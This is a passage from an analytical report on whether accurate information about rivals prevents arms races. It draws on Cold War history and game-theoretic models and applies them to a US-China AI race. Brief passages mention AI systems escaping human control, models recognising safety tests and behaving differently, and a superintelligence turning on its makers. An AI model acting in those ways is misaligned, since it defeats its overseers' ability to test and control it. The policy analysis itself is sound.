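Analysts could follow Soviet missile tests with radar and intercepted signals, but they couldn't tell how many missiles had gone into service. American U-2 spy planes had photographed only part of the country, so a failure to find launch sites proved little. Intelligence officers at Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers, said in briefings that ICBMs were hidden in barn silos and medieval monasteries.

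In August 1960 a satellite from the new Corona programme returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. The following spring Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the United States and Britain, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. By September 1961 analysts had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and they made their sharpest cut to the estimate of Soviet ICBM numbers.

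Their new estimate, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961, State Department edition), also explained the shortage. The first Soviet ICBM was powerful but cumbersome, and in about 1958 Soviet leaders had probably decided to deploy only a few and wait for a better model. The agencies had therefore misjudged that decision at least as much as Soviet production capacity. When they used satellites to correct their count of launchers, they also learned what Soviet leaders had intended, about three years after the decision.

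### What the truth changed

The United States had about 40 ICBMs in 1961, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues. It also had far more bombers. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara recalled about 6,000 American strategic warheads against about 300 Soviet ones. He had concluded within weeks of taking office that any gap was in America's favour. When he told a group of reporters, they rushed to publish the story, and Republicans demanded, perhaps jokingly, a rerun of the election. That same month, in a draft note for Congress, Sherman Kent, who oversaw the national estimates, admitted that nobody knew precisely how many ICBMs the Soviets had.

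The correction did reduce fear. Joseph Alsop, a columnist who had warned of a missile gap, told his readers in September 1961 that the Soviets had too few ICBMs to consider a surprise attack.

It also changed the bargaining over Berlin, where Khrushchev was pressing the Western powers to give way. In October McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, gave a speech about American strength that President Kennedy had approved. Time's *Our Real Strength* called the speech the administration's sternest warning yet to Russia. Soviet leaders now knew that Washington was aware of how few ICBMs they had.

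This may not have calmed Soviet leaders. McNamara thought that a Soviet leader who faced 20 American warheads for each of his own would be "scared to death", and might fire first in a crisis rather than lose his weapons on the ground. A year after Gilpatric's speech, the world came close to nuclear war because Khrushchev had sent medium-range missiles to Cuba. The Soviets had plenty of these, and many historians think he sent them partly because he was short of ICBMs. The truth about Soviet capabilities reassured Americans about a surprise attack, but it may have made the Soviet Union more willing to take risks.

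### Why America still built 1,000 missiles

The correction had much less effect on missile programmes. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the United States had more than 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. The New Republic gave figures from about that time of 800 land-based Minuteman ICBMs and 416 Polaris missiles for submarines, so the first total may include both kinds. Either way, the United States added most of these missiles after learning that it was ahead.

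McNamara explained that the government had to order missiles five to seven years before it could deploy them. In November 1962 he was planning for the Soviet force of the late 1960s, which no satellite could photograph. So he estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build by then and chose 1,000 Minuteman missiles to meet what he called the "most probable worst case". Carl Kaysen, a White House adviser, thought about 400 would be enough, and McNamara later told WGBH that Kaysen may well have been right. But the head of Strategic Air Command wanted 10,000, the Air Force's chief wanted 3,000, and Congress was also pressing for more.

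Good information about existing Soviet missiles could not show how many the Soviets would choose to build. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), McNamara said he believed the Soviets were not seeking the ability to destroy America's nuclear forces in a first strike. But he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant, because the United States would maintain its power to retaliate whatever the Soviets intended.

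The Soviets did build many more missiles. They had 91 ICBM launchers in mid-1963, and in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara expected 600 to 700 in the 1968 budget year. His caution may have been justified, or the American build-up may have provoked the Soviet one. McNamara later blamed arms races on an "action-reaction phenomenon" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2014). Some Soviet build-up was probably coming anyway, since Soviet leaders already wanted several hundred ICBMs, according to the September 1961 estimate.

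Learning the truth may still have kept the American force smaller. McNamara would have found it harder to refuse the Air Force's request for 3,000 missiles if the country had still believed it was behind, but no one can know how many he would have ordered.

### The German bomb

Fear of Nazi Germany was a major reason the United States started its atomic bomb project. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build such a weapon. The German army gave up hope of a wartime bomb in 1942, but the Allies didn't know this. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that German physicists had not even built a working reactor. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

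The news from Strasbourg was accurate and about as reassuring as news of a rival could be, yet Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the Manhattan Project because the German threat had gone. Rotblat recalled that many colleagues wanted to find out whether the bomb would work, while others hoped it would shorten the war with Japan. Some thought the project should stop but feared for their careers. The government had spent heavily on the weapon and could still use it against Japan, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who argued that the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

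Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing for the bomb." (Emery-Xu and colleagues describe this as a letter to Roosevelt, who had died in 1945.) His regret suggests that this news might have mattered more at the start. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and governments had committed little money. But news that a rival will fall short may be most useful before it is available. Nobody could have told Einstein in 1939 that the Germans would fail, because their project was only beginning.

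### Sputnik

Americans had overestimated Germany's progress towards a bomb, but they underestimated the Soviet satellite programme. They knew before Sputnik that the programme existed, and President Eisenhower saw no need to hurry the American one. After Sputnik's launch, his administration gave new priority to Vanguard, a repeatedly delayed satellite project. A Vanguard launch failed in December 1957, and an Army rocket put the first American satellite into orbit at the end of January 1958.

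According to Bird and Bird, the government also reacted by creating new science programmes and financial aid for students, and by starting or accelerating about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. From 1964 to 1966, NASA received more than 4% of the federal budget.

Sputnik showed that the Soviets could put a satellite into orbit, but it was poor evidence that they had many missiles ready to fire. The rocket that launched it was a version of their first ICBM, which needed so much supporting equipment that they deployed it at only one operational location. Many Americans still treated the satellite as proof of a large missile force. A rival's AI demonstration could mislead in the same way, since a model can be as good as it looks while its developer lacks the chips to run many copies of it.

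### Do the cases fit a pattern?

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their formal model with these races and two nuclear cases. They sort all of these cases by whether the rivals knew each other's capabilities and by the size of the gap between a capable leader and the state behind it.

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Private information** | Low risk: South Africa's nuclear weapons | High risk: the ICBM race |
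| **Public information** | High risk: the space race | Low risk: the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |

Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a state gives up if it knows it is far behind, but may gamble if it only suspects it is. Most members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty know that they are far behind the nuclear powers and accept limits in exchange for peaceful nuclear technology. Emery-Xu and colleagues also argue that two states will cut corners if they know they are close, but may stay calm if neither knows how close they are. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons without setting off a race. They conclude that the Soviet Union might have prevented a dangerous ICBM race by credibly revealing its capabilities.

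The ICBM race fits this scheme badly. The United States was ahead but thought it was behind, because Khrushchev had deceived it and its analysts had guessed wrong. States in the model can be uncertain about a rival, but they don't hold systematically false beliefs. The United States also built most of its missiles after it learned the truth, when a wide and well-known gap should have made the race less intense. By then the two countries were mainly building more missiles, which Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish from racing to develop a new technology.

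The other cases have problems too. South Africa was far behind the two superpowers, so the gap was hardly small. Treaty members have other reasons for restraint, including the threat of international retaliation. According to a note in the paper, the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races. Sputnik also belongs in both rows, since it gave Americans accurate information about Soviet satellites but helped mislead them about Soviet missiles. The table has only one chosen example in each cell, so it shows how the model could apply to history but provides little evidence that the model is right.

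### When the truth can calm

Accurate news can calm a leader only if it shows that the rival is weaker than he believed. The Soviet missile force and the German bomb program both proved weaker than American leaders had feared, but Sputnik caused alarm because it showed more Soviet strength than Americans had expected. An AI advisor's figures for Chinese computing power might therefore reassure a president who thinks China has caught up and alarm one who thinks it is far behind.

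A wide lead also helps, because the leader can slow down without falling behind. Analysts counted four Soviet ICBMs against 40 American ones, a gap that was hard to dispute even if they had missed a few. A president comparing AI programmes today would find a wide gap in chips but a gap of only months between released models, so the two measures could lead to different conclusions about the size of the lead.

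To calm a race, news of a rival's true strength must arrive before governments and companies have committed their money and people have committed their careers. Neither the satellite photographs nor the Strasbourg papers came early enough. AI companies have already spent heavily on data centres, so news that a rival is weaker than they thought might affect their next investments more than their past ones.

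For an accurate estimate to calm a race, leaders and the people who can overrule them must also believe it. Eisenhower had asked an aide to find out what became of the bomber gap, and the answer made him confident that the missile gap was exaggerated too. But he could not tell Congress about the U-2 flights, so his critics in the Senate thought he was complacent or misinformed. Even in September 1961, the Air Force rejected the new estimate and predicted about 250 Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1963, more than twice the true number. An advisor that relies on commercial satellite images and trade records has an advantage because doubters can check its evidence.

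None of these episodes met all four conditions, so history can't show that meeting them all would be enough. The bomber scare suggests it might not be. Analysts corrected their estimate of Soviet bombers but still assumed the Soviets wanted a force able to destroy American targets, so they expected missiles to fill that role instead. If a president is convinced that China wants to dominate the world through AI, a low estimate of its chips may only make him look for the threat elsewhere.

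### Christiano's case for sharing

Information about capabilities can also reduce risk by making people more afraid of the technology itself. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano argued for publishing much more about what AI systems can do. He was writing about ARC Evals, the evaluation group that later became METR, and his main concern was that AI systems could escape human control.

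Christiano thinks underestimating AI is the most dangerous mistake. A developer that underestimates its own model will spend too little on protecting it from theft, and may trust safety tests because it wrongly assumes the model can't tell them from real use. Governments are more likely to act once they know a system has dangerous abilities, and clear evidence makes reckless policies harder to defend. Christiano guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of per cent.

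The main objection is that the same information speeds up AI development. Investors who learn that models are better than they thought may spend more, and researchers who learn where models fail know what to fix. Christiano accepted both effects but thought them smaller than the benefits. He argued that the people pushing hardest already know what their models can do, so publication mostly informs outsiders. Faster progress now also uses up easy improvements that would otherwise come later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better *agents*, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks in steps, would slow later progress by about half a day. If a day of preparation is worth twice as much once AI is very powerful, the half day gained later makes up for the day lost now.

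Christiano estimated that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times as large as the downsides, but called this a wild guess. He also expected dangerous capabilities to become more obvious over time, which would leave less for published tests to reveal. His argument was therefore probably stronger in 2023 than it is now.

His reply to the objection is about the overall speed of AI development more than competition between countries. If evaluators show that a Chinese model can attack power grids, Washington may become more cautious about AI, more worried about China, or both. Sputnik mostly made Americans worry about the Soviet Union, and they responded by trying to catch up.

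## When would knowing a rival's intentions prevent a race?

In 1961 American leaders learned how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but they still had to guess how many it meant to build. The argument about AI advisors assumes that knowing a rival's plans would calm leaders in that position. Economists and political scientists have modelled races in which neither side knows what the other wants. In these models, learning a rival's true intentions can prevent a race, but only under fairly narrow conditions.

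### How much distrust a peaceful side can bear

In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) set out a simple version of the security dilemma, in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other feel less safe. Each of two players is either "normal" or "bad". A bad player always races. A normal player gets 1 if both sides hold back, *g* if only it races, −*l* if only it holds back, and 0 if both race. Since *g* is below 1 and *l* is above 0, a normal player prefers to do whatever its rival does, so two normal players are in a stag hunt.

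Let *r* be the chance that the rival is bad, and suppose that a normal rival would hold back. Holding back is then worth (1 − *r*) − *rl*, and racing is worth (1 − *r*)*g*. Restraint pays as long as

(1 − *r*) − *rl* ≥ (1 − *r*)*g*, which simplifies to *r* ≤ (1 − *g*)/(1 − *g* + *l*).

If *g* is 0.5 and *l* is 1, the limit is 0.5/1.5, or one third. The stag hunt at the start has these payoffs on a different scale, which is why government A had to be two thirds sure of B. If *l* is 4 instead, the limit falls to 0.5/4.5, or one ninth. A government that fears permanent domination has a very large *l*, so it can tolerate very little doubt.

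Peace is possible below the limit but not guaranteed, because if each side expects the other to race, both will, however peaceful they are. The perceived chance of being bad must also be below the limit for both sides. Suppose everyone knows that America is normal, but America sees a 40% chance that China is bad. If the limit is one third, America races. China knows about this fear and expects America to race, so it races too, even if it is normal and knows that America is normal too.

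### How a small fear can spread

*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) showed that even a 1% chance of facing a committed racer can make an arms race certain. The reasoning above would treat that chance as harmless. The result differs because peaceful governments in the paper's model vary in how easily they are frightened into racing.

In the model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. Building costs a government *c*, which only it knows. Being the only one to build brings a small benefit *b*, and being the only one without the new weapons brings a loss *d*, which is larger than any government's cost. A government with a cost below *b* always builds. Any other government builds if it thinks the rival is likely enough to build, which means that *c* is below (1 − *p*)*b* + *pd*, where *p* is its estimate of that probability.

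Suppose costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10, *b* is 0.1 and *d* is 11. Then 1% of possible governments always build. Given that 1% risk, any government with a cost below about 0.21 builds too, which raises the share to 2.1%. Governments can work this out, so they have to allow for a 2.1% risk, which raises the share to 3.3%, then 4.6%. The share passes 15% at the tenth step and 51% at the twentieth, and by the 27th every government builds. Yet all of them, including the 1% that always build, would have been better off if nobody had built.

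Fear spreads this way only if there are governments at every level of temptation to build. Baliga and Sjöström's "multiplier condition" requires that, for every cost *c*, the share of governments with lower costs, multiplied by *d*, is at least *c*. If 1% of governments always built and all the others had costs of at least 5, the 1% would not frighten the others into building. The model proves that a tiny fear can cause a race, but whether it would cause an AI race depends on how temptation is distributed among the leaders who might run one, which nobody knows.

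In the model, contagion cannot start if one side's preferences are *common knowledge*, meaning that both sides know them, know that the other knows them, and so on. If it were common knowledge that China's cost was 6, nearly every possible American government could safely hold back, and China would face only the original 1% risk. Reassurance about one side can therefore stop a panic that grew from tiny doubts, but it cannot help when one side has a substantial fear of the other, as in the example with the 40% chance.

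### When talk is enough

Cheap talk, meaning statements that cost nothing and bind nobody, looks useless here. Every government wants its rival to hold back, including one that plans to build, so all of them should claim to be peaceful. But Baliga and Sjöström found an equilibrium in which talk does convey information. It divides governments into three groups by their cost of building:

- *Very tough* governments have the lowest costs. They say "dove" and then build.
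- *Fairly tough* governments have slightly higher costs. They say "hawk".
- *Normal* governments have the highest costs and are by far the most common. They say "dove" and hold back if the other side says "dove" too.

Two hawks both hold back. A hawk and a dove both build.

Fairly tough governments admit to being hawks because they care most about matching what the rival does, and after a message of "hawk" each side knows what the other will do. Their honesty also stops fear of very tough governments from spreading through the fairly tough ones to the normal ones. A normal government that hears "dove" knows that its rival is either normal or very tough, and if very tough governments are rare enough, it can risk trusting the message. The chance of an arms race then falls from 100% to almost zero.

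The drawback is that a very tough government can exploit a normal one. Baliga and Sjöström's example is the 1935 naval agreement, in which Hitler agreed to limit his fleet to 35% the size of Britain's without intending to keep his word. The good outcome is also only one of several equilibria. In another, the two sides hold back only about half the time, and they can always ignore each other's words. Talk does not help in a prisoner's dilemma.

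The Chinese vice-premier's promise to avoid "unrestrained international competition" in AI was cheap talk, but in this model such a promise can help prevent a race if committed racers are rare and both sides treat the words as meaningful.

### A test with 160 people

Khan's 2017 University of Birmingham thesis, *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested both results in the laboratory. Each of 160 participants played once against an anonymous opponent. Their payoffs made 10% of them aggressive, 40% fairly aggressive and 50% normal. Each chose between two neutrally named options, one of which represented building weapons. Half the participants could first exchange free-form messages with their opponent for three minutes. In both the chat and no-chat groups, Khan set the payoffs for half the participants to meet a version of the multiplier condition.

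| Participants who chose to build | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| **Multiplier condition not met** | 22 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| **Multiplier condition met** | 26 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

The multiplier condition made no significant difference (*p* = 0.36), while the effect of chat was far too large to be chance. Khan suggests that participants did not follow the long chain of reasoning that contagion requires. The payoffs may also have contributed. Khan met the condition by lowering the normal players' cost of building from 9 to 8. At that cost, a normal player who expected every tougher opponent to build would earn 8.5 points on average from either option, so there was no strong reason to switch, which makes the experiment a weak test of contagion.

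Chat worked even better than the theory predicts. About four participants in each group of 40 were aggressive, and they earned more by building whether or not their opponent did. Yet only three participants of any kind built, so some aggressive players probably gave up money to keep a promise. The amount was small, since building against an opponent who held back earned an aggressive player two extra points, worth £1. A government that could win an AI race by breaking its word would be much more tempted to do so.

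### How often peaceful rivals end up racing

If most races involve at least one side that really is hostile, knowing a rival's intentions would prevent few of them. Andrew Kydd, who argued against Rosato that peaceful states can prove their motives, reached roughly that conclusion. *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd 1997) showed that a state can rationally fear a rival's military build-up even if neither side is biased. But in a 2005 book, which Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote, Kydd judged that "tragic" spirals between states that only want security are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts", especially as information improves.

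Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states each have an independent 20% chance of being hostile. Any pair with a hostile member races, and two peaceful states race by mistake 5% of the time. Both states are peaceful in 64% of pairs, so these mistaken, or "tragic", races occur in 3.2% of all pairs, while races with a hostile member occur in 36%. Only about 8% of races are therefore tragic, and better information would lower that share further.

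Acemoglu and Wolitzky challenge this conclusion for rivals that face each other repeatedly. In their model, the players take turns moving first. The other player sees that move before responding, but sometimes mistakes restraint for racing. The outcome then depends on whether both players know about the mistake.

If two normal players both know what each thinks it saw, they eventually settle into lasting restraint. If only the mistaken player knows what it thinks it saw, one early error can lock them into a permanent race. Say Beijing holds back and Washington wrongly concludes that it is racing. Washington races in response. Beijing does not know about the error, so it takes Washington's move as hostility and starts racing too, which seems to confirm what Washington believed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky see something similar in the dispute over Taiwan. At a 2022 conference, the American and Chinese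 defence ministers each said the other side was changing the status quo.

In another version, players remember only the rival's latest move, much as a new government may know that relations are bad without knowing how they became so. Normal players then fall into a race after a mistake but try restraint again at regular intervals. With payoffs *g* = 0.5 and *l* = 1, and a 10% chance that the rival is bad, the interval is 12 rounds if players misread restraint 1% of the time. If errors are ten times rarer, the interval grows to 118 rounds, because an apparent act of racing is much stronger evidence of hostility. In both cases, at least one of two normal players races in about 6% of rounds, because better observation makes mistakes rarer but the races that follow them longer.

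The players in these models care only about the current round, so they never take a risk now to rebuild trust for later. Real governments sometimes do, so permanent traps are probably less common than in the models. Still, whether a mistake is shared or private matters for AI advisors. An advisor that wrongly reported a secret Chinese training run would do less lasting harm if Washington told Beijing about the report.

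### When the truth does not reassure

If both sides could learn for certain whether the other is normal or bad, and each knew the other had learned it too, the benefit would depend on how suspicious they were before. With a trust limit of one third, two sides that each see a 40% chance of facing a bad rival will always race. Knowing each other's type would let them hold back whenever both are normal, which is 36% of the time.

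If each player sees only a 20% chance that the other is bad, normal players can already hold back. Both players are normal 64% of the time, and knowing each other's intentions cannot make mutual restraint more common than that. But a normal player that would have held back against a bad one now races too. Joint races become more common, although the normal player is better off for the warning. Knowing a rival's intentions therefore prevents the most races when distrust is just above the limit at which normal players can still hold back.

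In a prisoner's dilemma, where racing pays even against a rival that is sure to hold back, it prevents none.

Knowing that a rival is peaceful can also fail to prevent a race if the rival doesn't know you have learned this. Suppose a secret source convinces Washington that Beijing would gladly hold back if it felt safe. Beijing, unaware of the source, thinks Washington is still frightened and about to race, so it prepares to race too. Washington understands this and has to race, even though it now knows that Beijing is peaceful. To avoid the race, Washington would have to convince Beijing that it is no longer afraid, perhaps by exposing the source, but Beijing might doubt this because a hostile Washington would say the same thing.

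### Which game is the AI race?

Many people who write about AI treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon put the idea in the title of their report for the American research organisation RAND, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root 2026), also for RAND, starts with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium each country sabotages the other.

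*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, argues that the race is not a prisoner's dilemma if AI is dangerous enough. In its model, two sides choose whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, both get 0. If one side builds it and keeps control, that side gets *W* and the other loses *W*. With probability *q* the builder loses control, and both sides suffer a disaster of size *D*. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first.

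If the rival builds, building is always better, because it gives a side an even chance of winning and adds no risk of disaster. If the rival holds back, building is worth (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, and holding back is worth 0. Holding back is therefore better when

*q* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

The race is a prisoner's dilemma below that threshold and a stag hunt above it. The threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more, and concludes that an agreement between the United States and China should be possible in principle.

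Rescaling the payoffs to fit Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formula shows that a side can hold back only if the chance that its rival will race is at most 1 − (1 − *q*)*W*/(*qD*), where *q* is the chance of disaster, *W* is the value of winning and *D* is the harm from disaster. If *q* is exactly 10% and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, this limit is zero, so an agreement would require perfect trust.

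| Chance of losing control | Highest acceptable chance that the rival races |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 12% | 19% |
| 15% | 37% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 50% | 89% |

A small increase in the perceived danger of AI can therefore offset a lot of distrust. If leaders who put the risk at 12% came to put it at 20%, they could hold back even if they thought a rival was more likely than not to race. This gives evaluators another reason to publish evidence of dangerous capabilities, as Christiano wanted.

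The post is partly a reply to Hunter Ash, a commentator who thinks restraint makes no sense unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%, because a country that loses the race cannot retaliate. The post is right that this threshold does not depend on how bad losing would be, but the amount of trust a side needs does. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, and the risk of disaster is 20%, the highest acceptable chance that the rival will race falls from 56% to 38%. Ash's worry is a good reason to demand more assurance from a rival, but it does not turn the race into a prisoner's dilemma.

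Another objection, from a reader of the post, is that a leader might value winning as much as he fears disaster, for instance if he thinks superintelligence could save him from dying of old age. That would raise the threshold to 50%. The same reader thought losing might not be so terrible, because the winner would probably share many of the loser's values. If losing would hurt each side less than winning would help it, and the risk of disaster is low, both sides may even prefer a race to a joint pause. Reassurance couldn't prevent a race in that case, and neither side would want it.

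The post's model assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the loser's can too, each extra builder adds to the danger, and when the risk is high enough, a side does best to hold back even if its rival is racing. Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that the contest is not clearly an arms race, because going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish racer. A leader who believed this would not need to know the rival's intentions.

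### Could winning defeat the winner?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the case for racing to superintelligence undermines itself. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and infer three dangers from them.

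One risk of a race is war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, China or Russia would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. America could avoid this only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the project had progressed, or expected to win themselves. If they did not understand the stakes, America would have no reason to race. Katzke and Futerman think a project of that size would be almost impossible to hide. And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that America would have no time to spare for safety.

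Another danger is that an AI system that could defeat every army would be a mortal threat to its own makers if they lost control of it. The system would have to improve very fast to get that far ahead of other countries' systems, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it.

The last danger is to democracy. The few people in charge of such a system would have the same decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

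Katzke and Futerman conclude from these dangers that the race is a "trust dilemma", their term for a stag hunt. In their example, a state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. By Acemoglu and Wolitzky's formula, a state with these payoffs should hold back as long as it puts the chance that its rival will race below about 89%. That is why Katzke and Futerman think a treaty could survive imperfect verification.

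The result depends heavily on setting the payoff for holding back alone at 0. This makes facing a superintelligent rival without superintelligence of one's own barely worse than a race, although Katzke and Futerman also say that a state seeking survival sees being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If the payoff were −80, the acceptable chance of the rival racing would fall from 89% to 9%. The race would still be a stag hunt, but a treaty would need much better verification.

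In another of their examples, a government that fears disaster could still choose to build. Suppose America sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not, and considers the two outcomes equally bad. America builds, because 10% is less than 20%. If it became confident that the chance of China building was below 10%, it would hold back, so accurate information about China's intentions could decide whether America builds.

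Katzke and Futerman assume that both governments see the dangers clearly, but two leaders may disagree about the risk and so believe they are playing different games. If both think disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a leader who puts the risk at 20% sees a stag hunt, while one who puts it at 5% sees a prisoner's dilemma and will race whatever the other does. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's terms, the second leader is a bad player, even if he wishes nobody any harm. An advisor could not change his mind by proving that his rival is peaceful, but might change it with evidence that the technology is more dangerous than he thinks.

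## Can a rival prove its intentions by what it does?

A promise to hold back proves little, because a hostile government could make it too. Costly signals are the main exception to the claim that outsiders cannot establish a rival's intentions. These are actions that a hostile government would have to sacrifice too much to copy, but they work only if the sacrifice is small enough that a government that does intend to hold back will accept it.

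### How expensive a signal must be

Andrew Kydd worked out the conditions in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000). He concluded that two trustworthy sides can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, illustrate his model with these payoffs:

| Outcome for a side | If it is trustworthy | If it is untrustworthy |
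|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2 | 1 |
| It races alone | 1 | 2 |
| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back alone | −1 | −1 |

A trustworthy side has the preferences of a stag hunt, and an untrustworthy side has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Each side knows its own type but not its rival's. They play two rounds. The first is a test, and its payoffs are α times those of the second, which is the main decision. Each side believes the other is trustworthy with probability *t*.

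Suppose trustworthy sides hold back in the first round and untrustworthy ones race. Trustworthy sides then hold back again only if both sides held back the first time. This pattern lasts only if neither type would gain by breaking it.

An untrustworthy side could bluff by holding back in the first round. Bluffing costs it α whatever the rival does, since it gets α instead of 2α from a rival that holds back, and −α instead of nothing from one that races. In return, there is a chance *t* that it fools a trustworthy rival and gains 2 in the second round. Bluffing does not pay as long as

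α ≥ 2*t*.

A trustworthy side could lose its nerve and race in the first round. If it holds back instead, it gains α now and 2 later when the rival is trustworthy, and loses α when the rival is not. It takes the risk as long as

*t*(α + 2) ≥ (1 − *t*)α, which simplifies to α ≤ 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*) when *t* is below one half.

The stakes in the first round must therefore be high enough to deter a bluff but low enough that a trustworthy side is not afraid to go first.

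| Initial trust, *t* | Smallest α that deters a bluff | Largest α that a trustworthy side will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

At every level of trust, there is a first step that a trustworthy state would take and an untrustworthy one would not. Both would lose equally if the rival betrayed them, but only the untrustworthy state would give up a chance to exploit the rival. Kydd took this as good news for peaceful states, however suspicious they are. But when trust is low, the range of suitable steps is very narrow. At 5% trust, the first step must matter between 10% and 11% as much as the main decision. Both governments must also judge its importance alike, and nobody can measure the importance of a missile cut or a delayed AI model that precisely.

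### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd applied his model to Mikhail Gorbachev, who made several large concessions in the late 1980s. In December 1987 he and Ronald Reagan signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. In his *Speech to the United Nations, 1988*, on 7 December, Gorbachev announced further cuts over two years and asked for nothing in return.

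| Announced cut | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| 500,000 troops | 10% of the Soviet armed forces |
| 50,000 troops in Eastern Europe | 10% of those stationed there |
| Six tank divisions in Eastern Europe | More than 40% |
| 10,000 tanks | 23% of those in Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union |
| 8,500 artillery pieces | 16% of those in the same area |

The share of all troops is based on a total from the Heritage Foundation's *Responding to the Gorbachev Announcement*, and the next two shares come from the Los Angeles Times' *Pursuing Breathing Space With Unilateral Arms Cuts*. The tank and artillery shares are based on totals from the National Intelligence Council's *Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals* (1989), an American intelligence memorandum.

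Some of these cuts were better evidence of Soviet intentions than others. The Heritage Foundation pointed out that Moscow was running short of recruits, so even a hostile Soviet leader might have reduced the number of troops. Withdrawing tank divisions was more informative, and so was Gorbachev's promise to pull back units trained to cross rivers under fire. An army needs such forces more for invasion than for defence, so an aggressor would have been more reluctant to give them up.

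By September 1989, about halfway through the period, the National Intelligence Council estimated that up to 2,800 of the 5,300 tanks due to leave Eastern Europe had gone, along with three of the six divisions. In January Marshal Akhromeyev had said that the Soviets would destroy the tanks they withdrew, but they were instead using them to replace older models at home. They were also adding guns to the artillery battalions that stayed behind, increasing each from 18 to 24.

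The council still judged that the withdrawal was real and would significantly reduce Soviet fighting power in Eastern Europe. It thought Gorbachev's aims included saving money and persuading NATO to relax its own defence efforts, but a hostile leader who needed a pause would have wanted the same things. Soviet conventional forces in Europe would outnumber NATO's even after the cuts, according to CHNM's *National Intelligence Council Memorandum, Status of Soviet Unilateral Withdrawals*. Some officials under the new president, George H. W. Bush, suspected a plot to divide the alliance.

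The cuts helped even without settling that argument. They worked partly by reducing a capability, as the best signals of intention often do. With fewer tanks near the border, the Soviet Union was less able to launch a surprise attack, so the West had less to fear if it had misread Gorbachev.

### A test with 321 players

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model on 321 participants, nearly all of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. Participants played between 24 and 43 games each, with a new random partner every time. In each game they learned their own type and the chance (a third, a half or two thirds) that their partner was trustworthy. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second, in which a player could earn up to a dollar. Between rounds, players guessed their partner's type and earned 50 cents if they were right.

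Players responded to the stakes of the first round, which served as the signal, much as Kydd's model predicts. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when that round was worth least, because so many untrustworthy players were bluffing, and nearly 85% when it was worth most. Pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the second round when the first had been worth an intermediate amount.

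However, trustworthy pairs cooperated far less often than the model predicts. Yoder and Haynes tested 18 combinations of trust and first-round stakes, and in 14 of them every trustworthy pair should have cooperated in the second round. Averaged over all levels of trust, the cooperation rate was just over 40% at the most favorable stakes. Even when players knew that two thirds of their partners were trustworthy, the rate peaked at 54%. When only a third were trustworthy, between 60% and 80% of trustworthy pairs failed to cooperate even at middling stakes. Initial distrust mattered a lot in this experiment, although Kydd had thought it need not.

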